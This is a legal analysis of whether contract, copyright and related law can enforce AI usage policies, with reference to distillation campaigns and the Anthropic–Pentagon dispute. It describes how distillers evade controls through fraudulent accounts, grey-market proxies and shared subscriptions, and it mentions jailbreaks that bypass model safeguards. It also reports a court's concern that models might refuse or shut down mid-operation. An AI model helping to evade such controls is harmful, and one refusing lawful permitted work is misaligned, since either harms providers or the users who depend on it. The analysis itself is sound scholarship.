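# Contract, trade secret and anti-circumvention law as tools for enforcing AI usage policies

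## What usage policies forbid and how they are broken

An AI usage policy lists what a company forbids people to do with its AI model. OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini) each have one. The policy is usually part of the terms of service, a longer standard contract that the company (the provider) asks every user to accept. Some of the forbidden uses would hurt other people, such as building a weapon or making sexual images of a real person. Others would hurt only the provider's business, especially using the model's answers to train a rival model.

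A provider that wants damages or an injunction (a court order to stop) against someone who breaks its usage policy needs a recognised legal claim, which might come from any of four bodies of law. Contract law enforces promises. Trade secret law protects valuable information that its owner keeps secret. Computer fraud statutes punish people who get into computers without permission, and anti-circumvention law forbids breaking technical locks on copyrighted works. All four took shape before anyone sold access to a language model, so it is uncertain how well they apply. Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, reported that no model creator had yet gone beyond suspending accounts to seek money or an injunction under such terms. They doubted the terms were enforceable, so they thought the companies probably had good reason to hold back.

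### How people reach a model, and how they get around its rules

Most people use a model through a website or an app, while developers use a programming interface (API), which lets their own software send text to the model and receive the answer. Each request carries an API key, a secret string of characters that identifies the account. In its terms for developers, the Chinese provider DeepSeek (2025) calls the key "a necessary credential" and makes the account holder liable for the fees if it leaks. Anyone who has the key can use the model at the account holder's expense, and the provider may have no easy way to tell that person from the account holder.

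Users normally do not see the system prompt or the model weights. The system prompt is a set of instructions that the provider or an app developer gives the model before the user's message, for instance to keep a customer-service assistant on its subject. The weights are the numbers, set by training, that make up the model. Some providers publish their weights for anyone to download. When a provider keeps them on its own servers, the user receives only the model's outputs.

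Providers train their models to refuse certain requests, and many also filter inputs and outputs. A jailbreak is a prompt or technique that gets a model to do what those safeguards are meant to prevent. Henderson and Lemley cite several technical studies in which the safeguards were easily bypassed. They also note that better engineering can't stop every misuse, because a phishing email can look identical to an innocent one, and a filter that reads only the text can't tell them apart. In such cases, the provider has to rely on its rule against phishing and whatever legal remedies are available to enforce it.

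Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, needs no jailbreak. The distilling company sends a large set of prompts to the stronger model, stores the answers, and adjusts its own model's weights until that model answers in much the same way. The stronger model can also score the weaker one's attempts so that training rewards the better ones. Providers do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, and Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls the method "widely used and legitimate". Whether it breaches a usage policy depends on who does it and why. Anthropic's example is a prompt asking the model to act as an expert data analyst, which seems unremarkable until variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

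A lab in a country that the provider does not serve can get access through a transfer station, a grey-market proxy that resells access to a model. The operator forwards its customers' requests through a large pool of accounts, so the provider can't tell who is sending them. Anthropic found one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at the same time and mixed distillation requests with unrelated traffic. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

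### Four kinds of clause

The bans on building rivals, here called competition restrictions, are short and similar. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), the contract for individual users, forbid them to "Use Output to develop models that compete with OpenAI". Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* forbid using Claude to "build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models". Under Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026), developers may not "develop models that compete with the Services". The Chinese firm Moonshot, which Anthropic accuses of distilling Claude, has the same rule for its own customers. Moonshot AI's *Kimi Terms of Services* (2026), which apply in mainland China, bar unauthorised work on "models that may compete with the Service", and its *Kimi Code Community Guidelines* are blunter: "Don't use Kimi Code outputs to train other models". DeepSeek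 faces the same accusation, but its general terms of use expressly let customers use outputs for "training other models (such as model distillation)" (DeepSeek, 2026).

OpenAI and Anthropic both assign to the customer whatever rights they have in the output, yet these bans restrict what the customer may do with it. Anthropic makes the assignment subject to the customer's compliance with its terms, while OpenAI's consumer terms attach no such condition. OpenAI's agreement with business customers applies the ban "except for a Permitted Exception".

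Most of the terms in the usage policies themselves are safety restrictions, which aim to prevent harm to third parties. Anthropic's policy, as worded in May 2026, forbids developing "biological, chemical, radiological, or nuclear weapons or their precursors", according to ConductAtlas' *Provision record*. A revision took effect on November 12, 2026, and according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, it sorts the rules into universal standards, high-risk use cases and additional guidelines. Companies also ban users from defeating the safeguards themselves. OpenAI's users may not "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations", Google has a similar rule for its safety features, and Moonshot prohibits "jailbreak attacks" by name.

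Providers can waive these clauses and decide what counts as harm, which matters to anyone who hopes to use the clauses as safety regulation. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* provides for contracts with some government customers that tailor the restrictions to the customer's mission. A private company is free to do this with its own contract but could not do it with a statute. A legal tool strong enough to enforce one company's ban on nerve agents might well also enforce another's ban on dissent. Moonshot's list of forbidden content, which includes both terrorism and gossip, begins with content opposing the basic principles of China's constitution.

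Regional restrictions limit where a model may be used and, increasingly, who may use it. Google allows access only "within an available region". OpenAI's terms exclude embargoed countries and anyone trade law prohibits it from dealing with. Anthropic's contract incorporates a list of supported regions, which omits China. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (Anthropic, 2025) extended the exclusion to companies controlled from unsupported regions, wherever they operate. The threshold is direct or indirect ownership of more than 50 per cent, as Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) explains. Anthropic's stated reason is that authoritarian governments can compel these companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. The rule also excludes several of Anthropic's competitors, so it is hard to classify as either a safety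 measure or a competitive one.

The fourth kind of clause bans reverse engineering, which means studying a product to work out how it was made. OpenAI forbids attempts to discover the "source code or underlying components" of its services, except where the law protects such attempts. Its *Europe Terms of Use* contain the same exception. Google's ban is broader. Its customers may not "reverse engineer, extract or replicate any component of the Services", and "replicate" might cover distillation even without the separate ban on competing models. Although DeepSeek is open about outputs, it also bans reverse engineering.

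Violations of account rules may be the easiest to prove. OpenAI requires accurate registration details and forbids account sharing, and its business agreement bars customers from buying, selling or transferring API keys. Moonshot prohibits bulk registration. A company that gets access through a transfer station has probably helped break several of these rules before it sends its first prompt.

### The record of large-scale extraction

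In a letter to the US House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party on February 12, 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* quotes the letter, in which OpenAI also described networks of unauthorised resellers that help Chinese companies evade its controls. On the same day, Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at copying Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English.

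Anthropic published the most detailed account on February 23. It accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million of these, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000, or about one per cent. Anthropic attributed the campaigns through IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, what other companies had seen on their own platforms. It traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

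In June, Anthropic made a larger accusation in a letter to two US senators. It said that operators linked to Alibaba's AI lab had held more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through almost 25,000 accounts between April 22 and June 5. Reuters saw the letter, and eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (2026) summarises it. The average was roughly 26 exchanges per account per day, which a busy programmer could easily match. This helps to explain why these campaigns are hard to spot by looking at one account at a time. The February and June counts all come from Anthropic.

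In a joint advisory in September 2026, three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), also accused six Chinese firms of running distillation campaigns: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies wrote that these firms had extracted "billions of tokens" (the word fragments that models read and write) since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They called distillation the core of the firms' development strategy. They also described a cheaper method than paying for each request, in which a firm buys premium subscriptions in bulk and shares them among teams of developers.

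The advisory carries official weight, but it would need work before it could serve as evidence in a lawsuit. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, although both came out after that period. Their list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI offers as a free download, so using it breaks no rule about access to OpenAI's servers. These problems don't refute the general accusation, but a plaintiff would have to show which accounts queried which model, on what dates and under which version of the terms.

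The accused companies and China's government have said little in reply, and most of it does not address the distillation accusations. Alibaba's statement in eWeek's report that the claims had "no basis in fact or law" is about the US listing it as a Chinese military company, not about distillation. Before the 2026 accusations, DeepSeek said that the base version of its V3 model learned only from web pages and e-books, with no synthetic data, though some of those pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* reproduces this account, which covers only the first stage of training, while the agencies accuse DeepSeek of using distilled data for later stages as well. Martindale (2026) reported in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that China's government warned of "countermeasures" if the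 US tries to constrain Chinese models.

Critics have responded to the accusations more directly than the accused Chinese firms have. Computer Weekly pointed out that the American companies trained their own models on other people's work without permission, and that Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a class action over pirated books. It asked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google how their conduct differed from that of the Chinese firms, and received no response before publication.

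The remedies proposed so far are mostly technical, and neither Anthropic's February response nor the agencies' three immediate recommendations included a lawsuit. Anthropic's response was to improve detection, share information with other labs, tighten account checks and make its outputs less useful for training. The agencies' recommendations were similar, and included subtly altering the answers that suspected distillers receive.

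### The distiller and the evader

Each legal tool can be tested against two simplified cases. The first is the distiller, a foreign AI lab in a country where the provider does not sell. It collects outputs through thousands of false accounts, some of them belonging to a transfer station, and trains a rival model on those outputs. Most of its prompts are harmless. The immediate loss falls on the provider, although Anthropic argues that the public suffers too, because the copy is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards.

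The evader is one person who opens an account under a real name, pays for it in the ordinary way, and then jailbreaks the model to obtain harmful material, such as instructions for a weapon or a sexual image of a neighbour. Anthropic's consumer terms, for example, plainly state that the user is entering a contract and that the usage policy is part of it. But the provider may have no loss it can quantify, and the victim, if there is one, is not a party to the contract.

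Against either defendant, a provider must first establish who is bound by its terms. The evader accepted them, but the distiller may not have, since the transfer station's operator may hold the accounts. A lab can also buy recordings of other people's conversations with a model, a route that Martindale describes as elusive. The provider must then show that the law covers the defendant's conduct. The evader misuses the provider's system from inside, while the distiller trains its model later, on its own machines. The provider also needs a remedy worth more than closing the account, which it can do without a court. Finally, it must be able to collect from an individual who may have little money, or from a company whose assets and staff are in another country.

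## How terms of service bind a user and what a breach is worth

A provider that sues over its terms must first prove that the user agreed to them, but not that the user read them. *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) cites research in which only 0.2 per cent of internet users clicked through to the terms, and US courts enforce such contracts anyway. Courts look for fair notice of the terms and some act that signals agreement.

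### Notice and assent

The safest form for a provider is clickwrap, in which the user ticks a box or presses a button marked "I agree", because courts usually enforce it. They are more sceptical of browsewrap, in which the terms are linked somewhere on the site and the operator treats mere use as acceptance. Many sign-up pages use an intermediate form that lawyers call a sign-in wrap, in which the provider puts a notice near the button, with a link to the terms, that creating an account means accepting them. Most of the recent appeals are about sign-in wraps.

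In *Godun v. JustAnswer LLC* (2025), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and its neighbours, sets out its test for a sign-in wrap. The site must give reasonably conspicuous notice of the terms, and the user must then do something that unambiguously shows assent. JustAnswer charged people $1 to $5 to ask an expert a question and, under its terms, enrolled them in a subscription costing $46 to $60 a month. When customers sued, the company tried to move the case to private arbitration under a clause in those terms. It had to prove that a contract existed, and it couldn't. One version of its payment page had the notice in small text away from the button. The notice on other versions began "I agree" but never explained that clicking the button would count as agreement.

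Small differences in wording can decide these cases. In the Ninth Circuit's *Chabolla v. ClassPass* (2025), the notice read "By signing up you agree", but the button was labelled "Continue", so the customer had not clearly agreed to anything. A trial court later reached a different result on another ClassPass screen. *Remember When the Ninth Circuit Rejected Classpass’ TOS Formation?* (Goldman, 2026) explains that this screen had a clear heading at the top and that the customer had gone on to create an account through Facebook. The Ninth Circuit (2026) applied the same two-part test in August.

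Other courts have reached different results depending on the design of the screen. Proskauer's *Online Contract Formation Turns on Design and Context* (2026), a law firm's review, compares two appeals from this year. The Eleventh Circuit refused to bind a video subscriber because the link to the terms was in small grey text beneath two large red buttons. The Sixth Circuit called the question before it "close" but bound a man who had asked for mortgage quotes, because the notice was directly below the button and he could expect a continuing relationship with the company. In a Pennsylvania case against Cleo AI, a finance app, the trial judge held that users were not bound by clicking "Continue" on a 2019 screen, but that the two plaintiffs who had clicked "I agree" on a 2025 screen were bound.

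The doctrine is somewhat unsettled. Judge Ryan Nelson, who wrote the *Godun* opinion, also wrote a concurrence arguing that his court was wrong to require sites to spell out which click counts as assent. In all these cases the company was using its terms to keep a customer out of court, but a provider suing a user for breach would need to prove the same two things.

A large AI company should not find it hard to show that users agreed to its terms. It can put an "I agree" box in front of every new account and keep a record of each version of the screen. The evader, who signed up under a real name and paid, has little basis for denying agreement. The distiller may have used a script to open its accounts, but nearly every US state has adopted a uniform law under which software can form a contract for the person who deploys it, even if no human looks at the screen. A poorly placed link to the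 terms also does not excuse someone who actually knew them. In *Register.com v. Verio* (2004), a federal appeals court in New York held a company to terms that it saw every day as it queried a database, although it had never clicked to accept them. A lab whose own terms ban distillation would also struggle to claim that it did not expect such a rule.

Changes to the terms are more of a problem. Newman and Sawicki found that the overwhelming majority of AI providers reserve the right to change their terms at any time. But in *Douglas v. Talk America* (2007), the Ninth Circuit held that a company can't bind an existing customer to new terms just by posting them on its website. A provider that tightens its usage policy should therefore ask existing users to click to accept the new terms, or the old ones may still govern their accounts.

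### Who is a party

A contract binds the people who made it, and with a distiller it may be hard to tell who they are. An employee who clicks "I agree" binds the employer if the employer authorised this or led the provider to reasonably believe it had. Anthropic traced accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers. That evidence would help show that DeepSeek was bound, but a court would still want to know whether the researchers were doing their jobs or experimenting on their own.

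A user who accepts the terms under a false name is still a party to the contract, though identifying that user is difficult. Because the provider was deceived, it may choose to cancel the contract.

It is harder to tell whether the contract binds a lab that gets access through the transfer station. If the station's operator opened accounts on the lab's instructions and under its control, the operator was the lab's agent. The law of agency then generally makes the lab a party to the contract, even if the provider had never heard of it, unless the contract excludes it. A lab could argue that the provider's own ban on companies from its country excluded it, so the contract never bound it. A judge might not be persuaded, but the provider would have to answer the argument. More often, probably, the operator buys access on its own account and resells it to anyone who pays, in which case its customers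 have promised the provider nothing.

The provider might still sue such a customer for inducing the operator to break its contract with the provider. This is a tort (a civil wrong that doesn't depend on a promise), and in California the provider must show that the customer knew of the contract and acted to bring about the breach. A lab that used a transfer station because the provider had shut it out probably knew of the contract, but a student who used the same service because it was cheap may not have.

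Someone who finds outputs posted online is even further from being bound by the terms. Users can generally publish their outputs, and a stranger who downloads them has not agreed to the terms. Henderson and Lemley compare the AI developer's position to that of a dictionary publisher trying to control how readers use the words they learned. They mention a news report that a prominent researcher left Google because it had trained on outputs from GPT-4, an OpenAI model. Google denied training its chatbot on ChatGPT data. If a company did train on conversations that ChatGPT users had posted publicly, OpenAI would have a contract only with the users.

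The provider can easily enforce the contract against the evader, but can enforce it against the distiller only if it can connect the distiller to the accounts. Recovering money is harder from the evader than from the distiller.

### What the provider can recover

Contract damages are meant to compensate the injured party by putting it where it would have been had the other side kept its promise. They do not punish, and they normally do not cover harm to anyone outside the contract. California law also requires damages to be clearly ascertainable in their nature and origin.

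In the distiller's case the provider can at least claim lost profits, but these may be far smaller than the distiller's sales. In an invented example, a distiller's new model brings in $100 million. Sixty million of that comes from a country the provider refuses to serve, so the provider lost no sales there. Half of the remaining $40 million comes from customers who would otherwise have bought from the provider, which makes $20 million in lost revenue. Serving them would have cost $12 million, so the lost profit is $8 million. But the distiller also attracted customers with its low prices and its own engineering, and the provider can trace only a quarter of the loss to the copied outputs. That leaves a claim for $2 million, and much of the evidence for each step is in the distiller's files abroad.

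The provider may have an easier claim if the distiller shared premium subscriptions among many users, as the US agencies described in September. If each subscription costs $200 a month and the team uses it for work that would cost $1,500 a month through the API (again, invented numbers), the difference for 1,000 subscriptions over three months is $3.9 million. The provider can prove the usage from its own logs. The distiller would reply that it would never have paid the full price, and that the provider would never have sold to it.

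A provider's own contract may also limit what it can recover. Business agreements often bar both sides from claiming lost profits. Unless the agreement makes an exception for breaches of the use restrictions, that clause could defeat the strongest part of the provider's claim.

Courts occasionally base an award on what the defendant gained instead of what the plaintiff lost. In *Kansas v. Nebraska* (2015), the US Supreme Court ordered Nebraska to pay $3.7 million for Kansas's losses after Nebraska took too much water from a shared river. It added $1.8 million of Nebraska's gains because Nebraska had knowingly risked breaking the states' agreement. That case concerned an agreement between states, approved by Congress. Courts rarely make such an order over a commercial contract, though a distiller that saved years of research by breaking its promise would seem a natural target.

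A user who evades a provider's safeguards may owe it almost nothing for breach of contract. Suppose he pays $20 a month and uses a jailbreak to make a sexual image of his neighbour, who loses $50,000 in earnings and medical costs. The provider can't claim her $50,000 as its own loss. It spends four hours of staff time on the incident, worth $300, and a court might not award even that if the provider would have paid the staff anyway. If the provider proves a breach but no loss, it gets nominal damages, often a single dollar. The contract claim would be no larger if he had instead obtained instructions for a weapon and not yet used them, even though the danger could be enormous.

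An indemnity clause requires the user to reimburse the provider for claims that other people bring because of what the user did. If the neighbour sued the provider and won $50,000, the provider could demand that sum from the evader. Newman and Sawicki found indemnities in virtually all the terms they studied, although they were interested in copyright claims. The clause is worth something only if the provider is liable to the victim and the user can afford to pay.

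### Agreed damages, injunctions and claims by victims

A provider could avoid having to prove its losses by setting the damages for a breach in advance. The social network X did this in November 2024, when it added a charge of $15,000 per million posts for anyone who views more than a million in a day. An AI company could set a similar rate for outputs that a customer uses to train a rival model.

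Courts refuse to enforce such a clause if it is really a penalty. In California, a business that wants to escape the charge must show that it was unreasonable when the parties made the contract. For consumers the rule is reversed, and the charge is void unless the actual damage would be impracticable or extremely difficult to fix. A fixed sum for distillation could survive because lost profits are hard to calculate. A $10,000 charge for one jailbreak by a consumer looks much weaker, because even if the provider argues that its damage is hard to measure, a court may conclude that there was hardly any.

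English courts may be more willing to enforce a fixed charge for breaking a safety restriction. Since 2015 they have asked whether such a charge is out of all proportion to the innocent party's legitimate interest in having the promise kept. In *ParkingEye v. Beavis*, the UK Supreme Court upheld an £85 charge against a motorist who had overstayed in a free car park. The operator had lost nothing, but it had a legitimate interest in keeping spaces available to other drivers. By analogy, an AI company might defend a modest charge for breaking its safety rules. However, £85 would not deter someone trying to build a weapon, and a charge large enough to do so might fail the test.

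A court can grant an injunction without putting a money value on the breach, and a person who disobeys one risks fines or prison for contempt. Under the usual federal test, from *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), the plaintiff must show that it has suffered irreparable injury, that money would not be an adequate remedy, that the balance of hardships favours an order and that the order would not harm the public interest. A provider suing a distiller has a stronger argument here than it does for damages, because the uncertainty that makes lost profits hard to prove is also a reason to think that money won't repair the harm. A judge could order the lab to stop querying the model. An order to stop using a model the lab has already trained would be a much bigger step, and the provider would have to show that model's connection to the breach.

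The same test is a poor fit for a case against an evader, because the provider must show irreparable injury to itself and the person in danger is someone else. The provider can point to harm to its reputation and argue that the public interest favours an order, but it is still asking a court to protect third parties through a contract they didn't sign.

Those third parties could try to enforce the promise themselves. Under the California Supreme Court's decision in *Goonewardene v. ADP* (2019), an outsider may sue on a contract only if the outsider would benefit from it, a motivating purpose of the parties was to provide that benefit, and the lawsuit fits their objectives and reasonable expectations. A ban on sexual images of real people seems to exist for the sake of those people. But the provider may answer that it wrote the ban to protect itself, and standard terms commonly state that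 only the parties can enforce them. A victim will usually do better with a privacy claim or a claim under a statute on intimate images, since neither depends on the provider's terms.

Consumer law limits which terms a provider can enforce against individual users. Under the EU's 1993 directive on unfair terms, a standard term does not bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance at the consumer's expense. The directive's list of terms that may be unfair includes those requiring disproportionately high compensation for a breach. Britain has similar rules. US law has no equally general test, but courts can strike down terms as unconscionable, which roughly means that one side imposed them and they are grossly unfair. A rule against building weapons would pass any of these tests, but clauses setting what a user owes for breaking it are more open to challenge.

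Newman and Sawicki's results suggest that a court could find much to object to in these terms. Their research assistants collected the terms between January and May 2025, and at least two people coded each set. Most sets limit what a user can recover from the provider, and a substantial majority exclude liability for at least negligence. Arbitration clauses appear in 51 per cent, compared with 66 per cent in an earlier study of other online contracts. The terms for 73 of the 86 products give the provider a licence to whatever users submit, often for almost any purpose. The study excluded products sold mainly under private contracts, so it offers little evidence about what large businesses negotiate. Newman and Sawicki want lawmakers to void the worst clauses and consider penalties for using them, because people obey terms that no court would enforce. The same effect helps providers enforce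 usage policies, since a user who believes a rule is binding may follow it whether or not a court would enforce it.

### Closing the account

Given these remedies, it makes sense that providers mostly respond to breaches by closing accounts. Suspension is quick and cheap, needs no proof of loss, and works the same way whether the user broke a safety restriction or a competition restriction. For a company whose business depends on the model, losing access can hurt far more than a damages award. The contract still gives the provider a defence if the user sues over the closure.

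Closing an account does much less to someone who expected to lose it. By Anthropic's figures, the campaigns it reported in February 2026 averaged about 670 exchanges per fraudulent account, and the Alibaba campaign averaged about 1,150. An operator with thousands of accounts can treat each closure as a running cost, as long as a new account costs less than its outputs are worth. To return, a banned user may need only a new email address and another payment card. A provider can ask for identity documents, but this burdens honest users, and a transfer station can pay real people to register. The banned user can also go to a competitor or download a model that no one can switch off.

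Providers could share lists of banned users, which would help against organised campaigns. It would also make one company's mistake much more harmful to an innocent person. Without a court, no neutral party decides whether the user broke the rules, and the terms usually leave that decision to the provider.

Suspension also depends on the provider being able to see what users do and to cut them off. When a customer runs the model on its own secure systems, the provider may be able to do neither.

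### Anthropic and the US Defense Department

Anthropic had to rely on a contract to limit how its most powerful customer used Claude. US defence and intelligence agencies had used the model since 2024, and in July 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The usage policy for this work was looser than the public one. It allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described the policy as "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not enforce it technically, see the department's prompts or shut down a deployed model.

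Even the contract was indirect, since the companies supplying Claude to the department, not the department itself, had agreed to the policy. That would have complicated any lawsuit for breach, because a subcontractor normally has no contract claim against the US government. The court that hears large contract claims against the government also generally awards money and cannot order it to keep a promise.

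No breach occurred. In autumn 2025 the department demanded a new clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do with data about Americans. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it provide the service without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because one treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

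Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. The formal designation, which followed in early March, rested on a law about the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage a national security system. On March 4, the day Anthropic received the letter, the department's negotiator emailed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about a draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

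Anthropic sued on March 9, and on March 26 Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco issued a preliminary injunction against the measures. The injunction restored the position before February 27, but it did not require the department to use Claude or accept Anthropic's terms, and it left the department free to switch lawfully to another provider. In her final ruling on August 27, Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a fair process and gone beyond the supply chain statute. Those findings limit how a government may treat a critic, but they didn't make the usage policy any more enforceable as a contract.

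A second case went against Anthropic. Hegseth had also designated the company under a separate supply chain law, and challenges to that designation go to the D.C. federal appeals court. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, that court refused in April to suspend the designation while it considered the case. On September 25 it upheld the designation 2–1. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority found Hegseth's decision reasonable and cited the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations.

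That reasoning seems to conflate the usage policy with refusals trained into the model. On the evidence before Lin, the policy could not stop a model from doing anything. Trained refusals can block a request, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had encountered some in 2025 while using the ordinary commercial version. But a customer can reasonably worry that a company with strong views on how its product is used will train those views into the next model. The department made roughly that argument in San Francisco, where Lin found nothing in the record to suggest that Anthropic would sabotage its model.

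The dispute shows how much a safety restriction depends on bargaining power. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had other vendors that had never raised such concerns, and Lin agreed that the department was free to choose among them. Anthropic estimated that the full set of sanctions could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", many times the value of the agreement it was trying to protect. Few companies would hold out against a loss that large, and a company that gives in can remove the restriction from its contract without asking the people the restriction was meant to protect.

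The designation that the D.C. Circuit upheld remains in place. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted on November 20 that the full court would probably agree, since it has overturned rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

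## When copyright and competition law override a term

A US court may refuse to enforce a term even if the user clearly agreed to it. For AI companies, the most likely reason is copyright law. Providers probably don't own their models' output, and some courts will not let a company use a contract to forbid copying that copyright law allows. Competition law is a separate ground for objecting, mostly to bans on building rival models.

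### Who owns the output

US copyright law protects only works with a human author. In March 2023 guidance, the Copyright Office said it would not register material a machine produced without human creative input, and that a prompt alone is often not enough. It compared prompts to "instructions to a commissioned artist". If someone asks for a poem about copyright law in the style of Shakespeare, the model determines the rhymes and the words. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., confirmed that a machine cannot be an author.

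A person who arranges or heavily reworks outputs can own that contribution. For example, the Copyright Office registered a graphic novel as a compilation but excluded its individual AI-generated images. The provider has a weaker claim than the user because it did not write the prompt. Henderson and Lemley conclude that the provider has no copyright in the outputs to enforce, and they doubt that it has copyright in model weights. Anthropic's consumer terms allow for the possibility that it has no rights in outputs by adding "if any" to the rights they assign.

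The answer might be different under British law. A 1988 statute gives the copyright in a computer-generated work to whoever made the arrangements necessary for its creation, who could be the provider or the user. The government has consulted on abolishing that rule.

A provider that owned the copyright in its model's outputs could sue people who never accepted its terms, including a lab that bought recordings of other people's conversations. For registered works, it could claim statutory damages without proving a loss. It could also attach conditions to its permission to copy, so that a customer who broke one would infringe the copyright as well as breach the contract. Without copyright, the provider has only the contract, and a defendant can argue that a contract should not restrict copying that Congress left free.

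### Express preemption

Contract law in the US is mostly state law, and federal copyright law displaces, or "preempts", state-law claims that overlap with it too closely. Section 301 of the Copyright Act sets two conditions for express preemption. The material must be of a kind that copyright deals with, such as text or images, and the right that the plaintiff asserts must be equivalent to one of a copyright owner's exclusive rights, such as copying or adapting a work. Courts usually test equivalence by asking whether the plaintiff must prove an "extra element" that a copyright claim doesn't require and that changes the nature of the claim. Having to prove that the defendant lied is enough, but having to prove that the defendant copied deliberately is not.

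Appeals courts disagree about whether a broken promise is enough to keep a contract claim from being overridden by copyright law. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), ProCD had put the contents of thousands of phone directories on CD-ROMs and sold them to consumers under a licence that barred commercial use. Matthew Zeidenberg bought a copy and sold access to the listings online. The Seventh Circuit enforced the licence even though it assumed that copyright did not protect the listings. Judge Frank Easterbrook reasoned that copyright binds everyone while a contract binds only the people who accept it, so the two rights are not equivalent. Many courts have followed this reasoning, under which almost any contract survives.

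Genius, a website where music fans transcribe song lyrics, lost a similar case in New York. It accused Google of displaying lyrics copied from its site in breach of its terms. Genius did not own the lyrics, and Google argued that it had paid the owners. In *ML Genius v. Google*, the Second Circuit (2022) upheld the dismissal of the contract claim because Genius was asserting the same control over copying that copyright law already gives copyright owners. *Does Copyright Law Preempt Contractual Provisions Imposing AI-Related Usage*, an analysis by the law firm Perkins Coie, describes this as the minority approach and traces it to a 2001 Sixth Circuit decision. The *Genius* ruling was a summary order, which does not bind later panels, but the Second Circuit had taken the same approach in a binding 2019 decision. The Supreme Court declined to hear Genius's appeal in 2023.

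Two appellate rulings from 2025 did little to settle the disagreement. The Second Circuit upheld the dismissal of former congressman George Santos's suit against television host Jimmy Kimmel. Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Santos v. Kimmel* explains that the contract claims had more basic defects, including that Santos was not a party to the contract. In December, according to Bloomberg Law's *Case: Copyrights/Procedure* (2025), the Fifth Circuit agreed that copyright law preempted a record company's state-law claims, but that dispute was over a band's music, not online terms.

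### Conflict preemption

A claim that passes the section 301 test can still fail if enforcing it would obstruct the purposes of federal copyright law. Courts have seldom used this doctrine, called conflict preemption, against contracts, but Judge William Alsup of the federal trial court in San Francisco did so in *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024). Bright Data had collected and sold public posts from X, although X's terms forbade it. X does not own its users' posts and has only a non-exclusive licence to show them.

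Alsup held that copyright law barred the claims about copying and selling the posts. X was trying to exclude others from material, although its licence gave it no right to exclude anyone. Its terms also left no room for fair use, the rule that allows some copying without the owner's consent, and they restricted usernames and other fragments that Congress had left free for anyone to use. He added that the case involved "a massive regime of adhesive terms", which users must take or leave, rather than a contract negotiated between two sophisticated companies.

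Guy Rub, a law professor, welcomed the decision on Eric Goldman's blog in *X Corp. v. Bright Data is the Decision We've Been Waiting For*. He noted that conflict preemption let Alsup avoid "a host of Ninth Circuit cases" that had rejected express preemption of contract claims. Alsup's theory is probably a bigger threat to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google than *Genius* is, because all three are based in California, where Ninth Circuit law applies. But Alsup was a trial judge, so his decision does not bind any other court.

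### Which terms are at risk

Henderson and Lemley think that copyright law is most likely to preempt bans on training rival models. They see *Genius* as nearly the same as distillation, because the plaintiff had no copyright in the text and used its terms to stop a competitor from copying it and making something with the copies. All of Alsup's objections also apply to these bans. They give the provider control over text that the provider does not own and has told the customer they can have. They also deny the customer a fair use argument that providers make when they train on other people's work.

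A provider might do better to charge for a use than to ban it. Even strict courts usually enforce a promise to pay, because payment is not one of a copyright owner's exclusive rights. An extra charge for using outputs in training, or a claim for unpaid API fees against a lab that shared cheap subscriptions, would therefore be safer from express preemption than a ban. A judge who agreed with Alsup might still object, because Alsup counted X's wish to be paid for the data against X.

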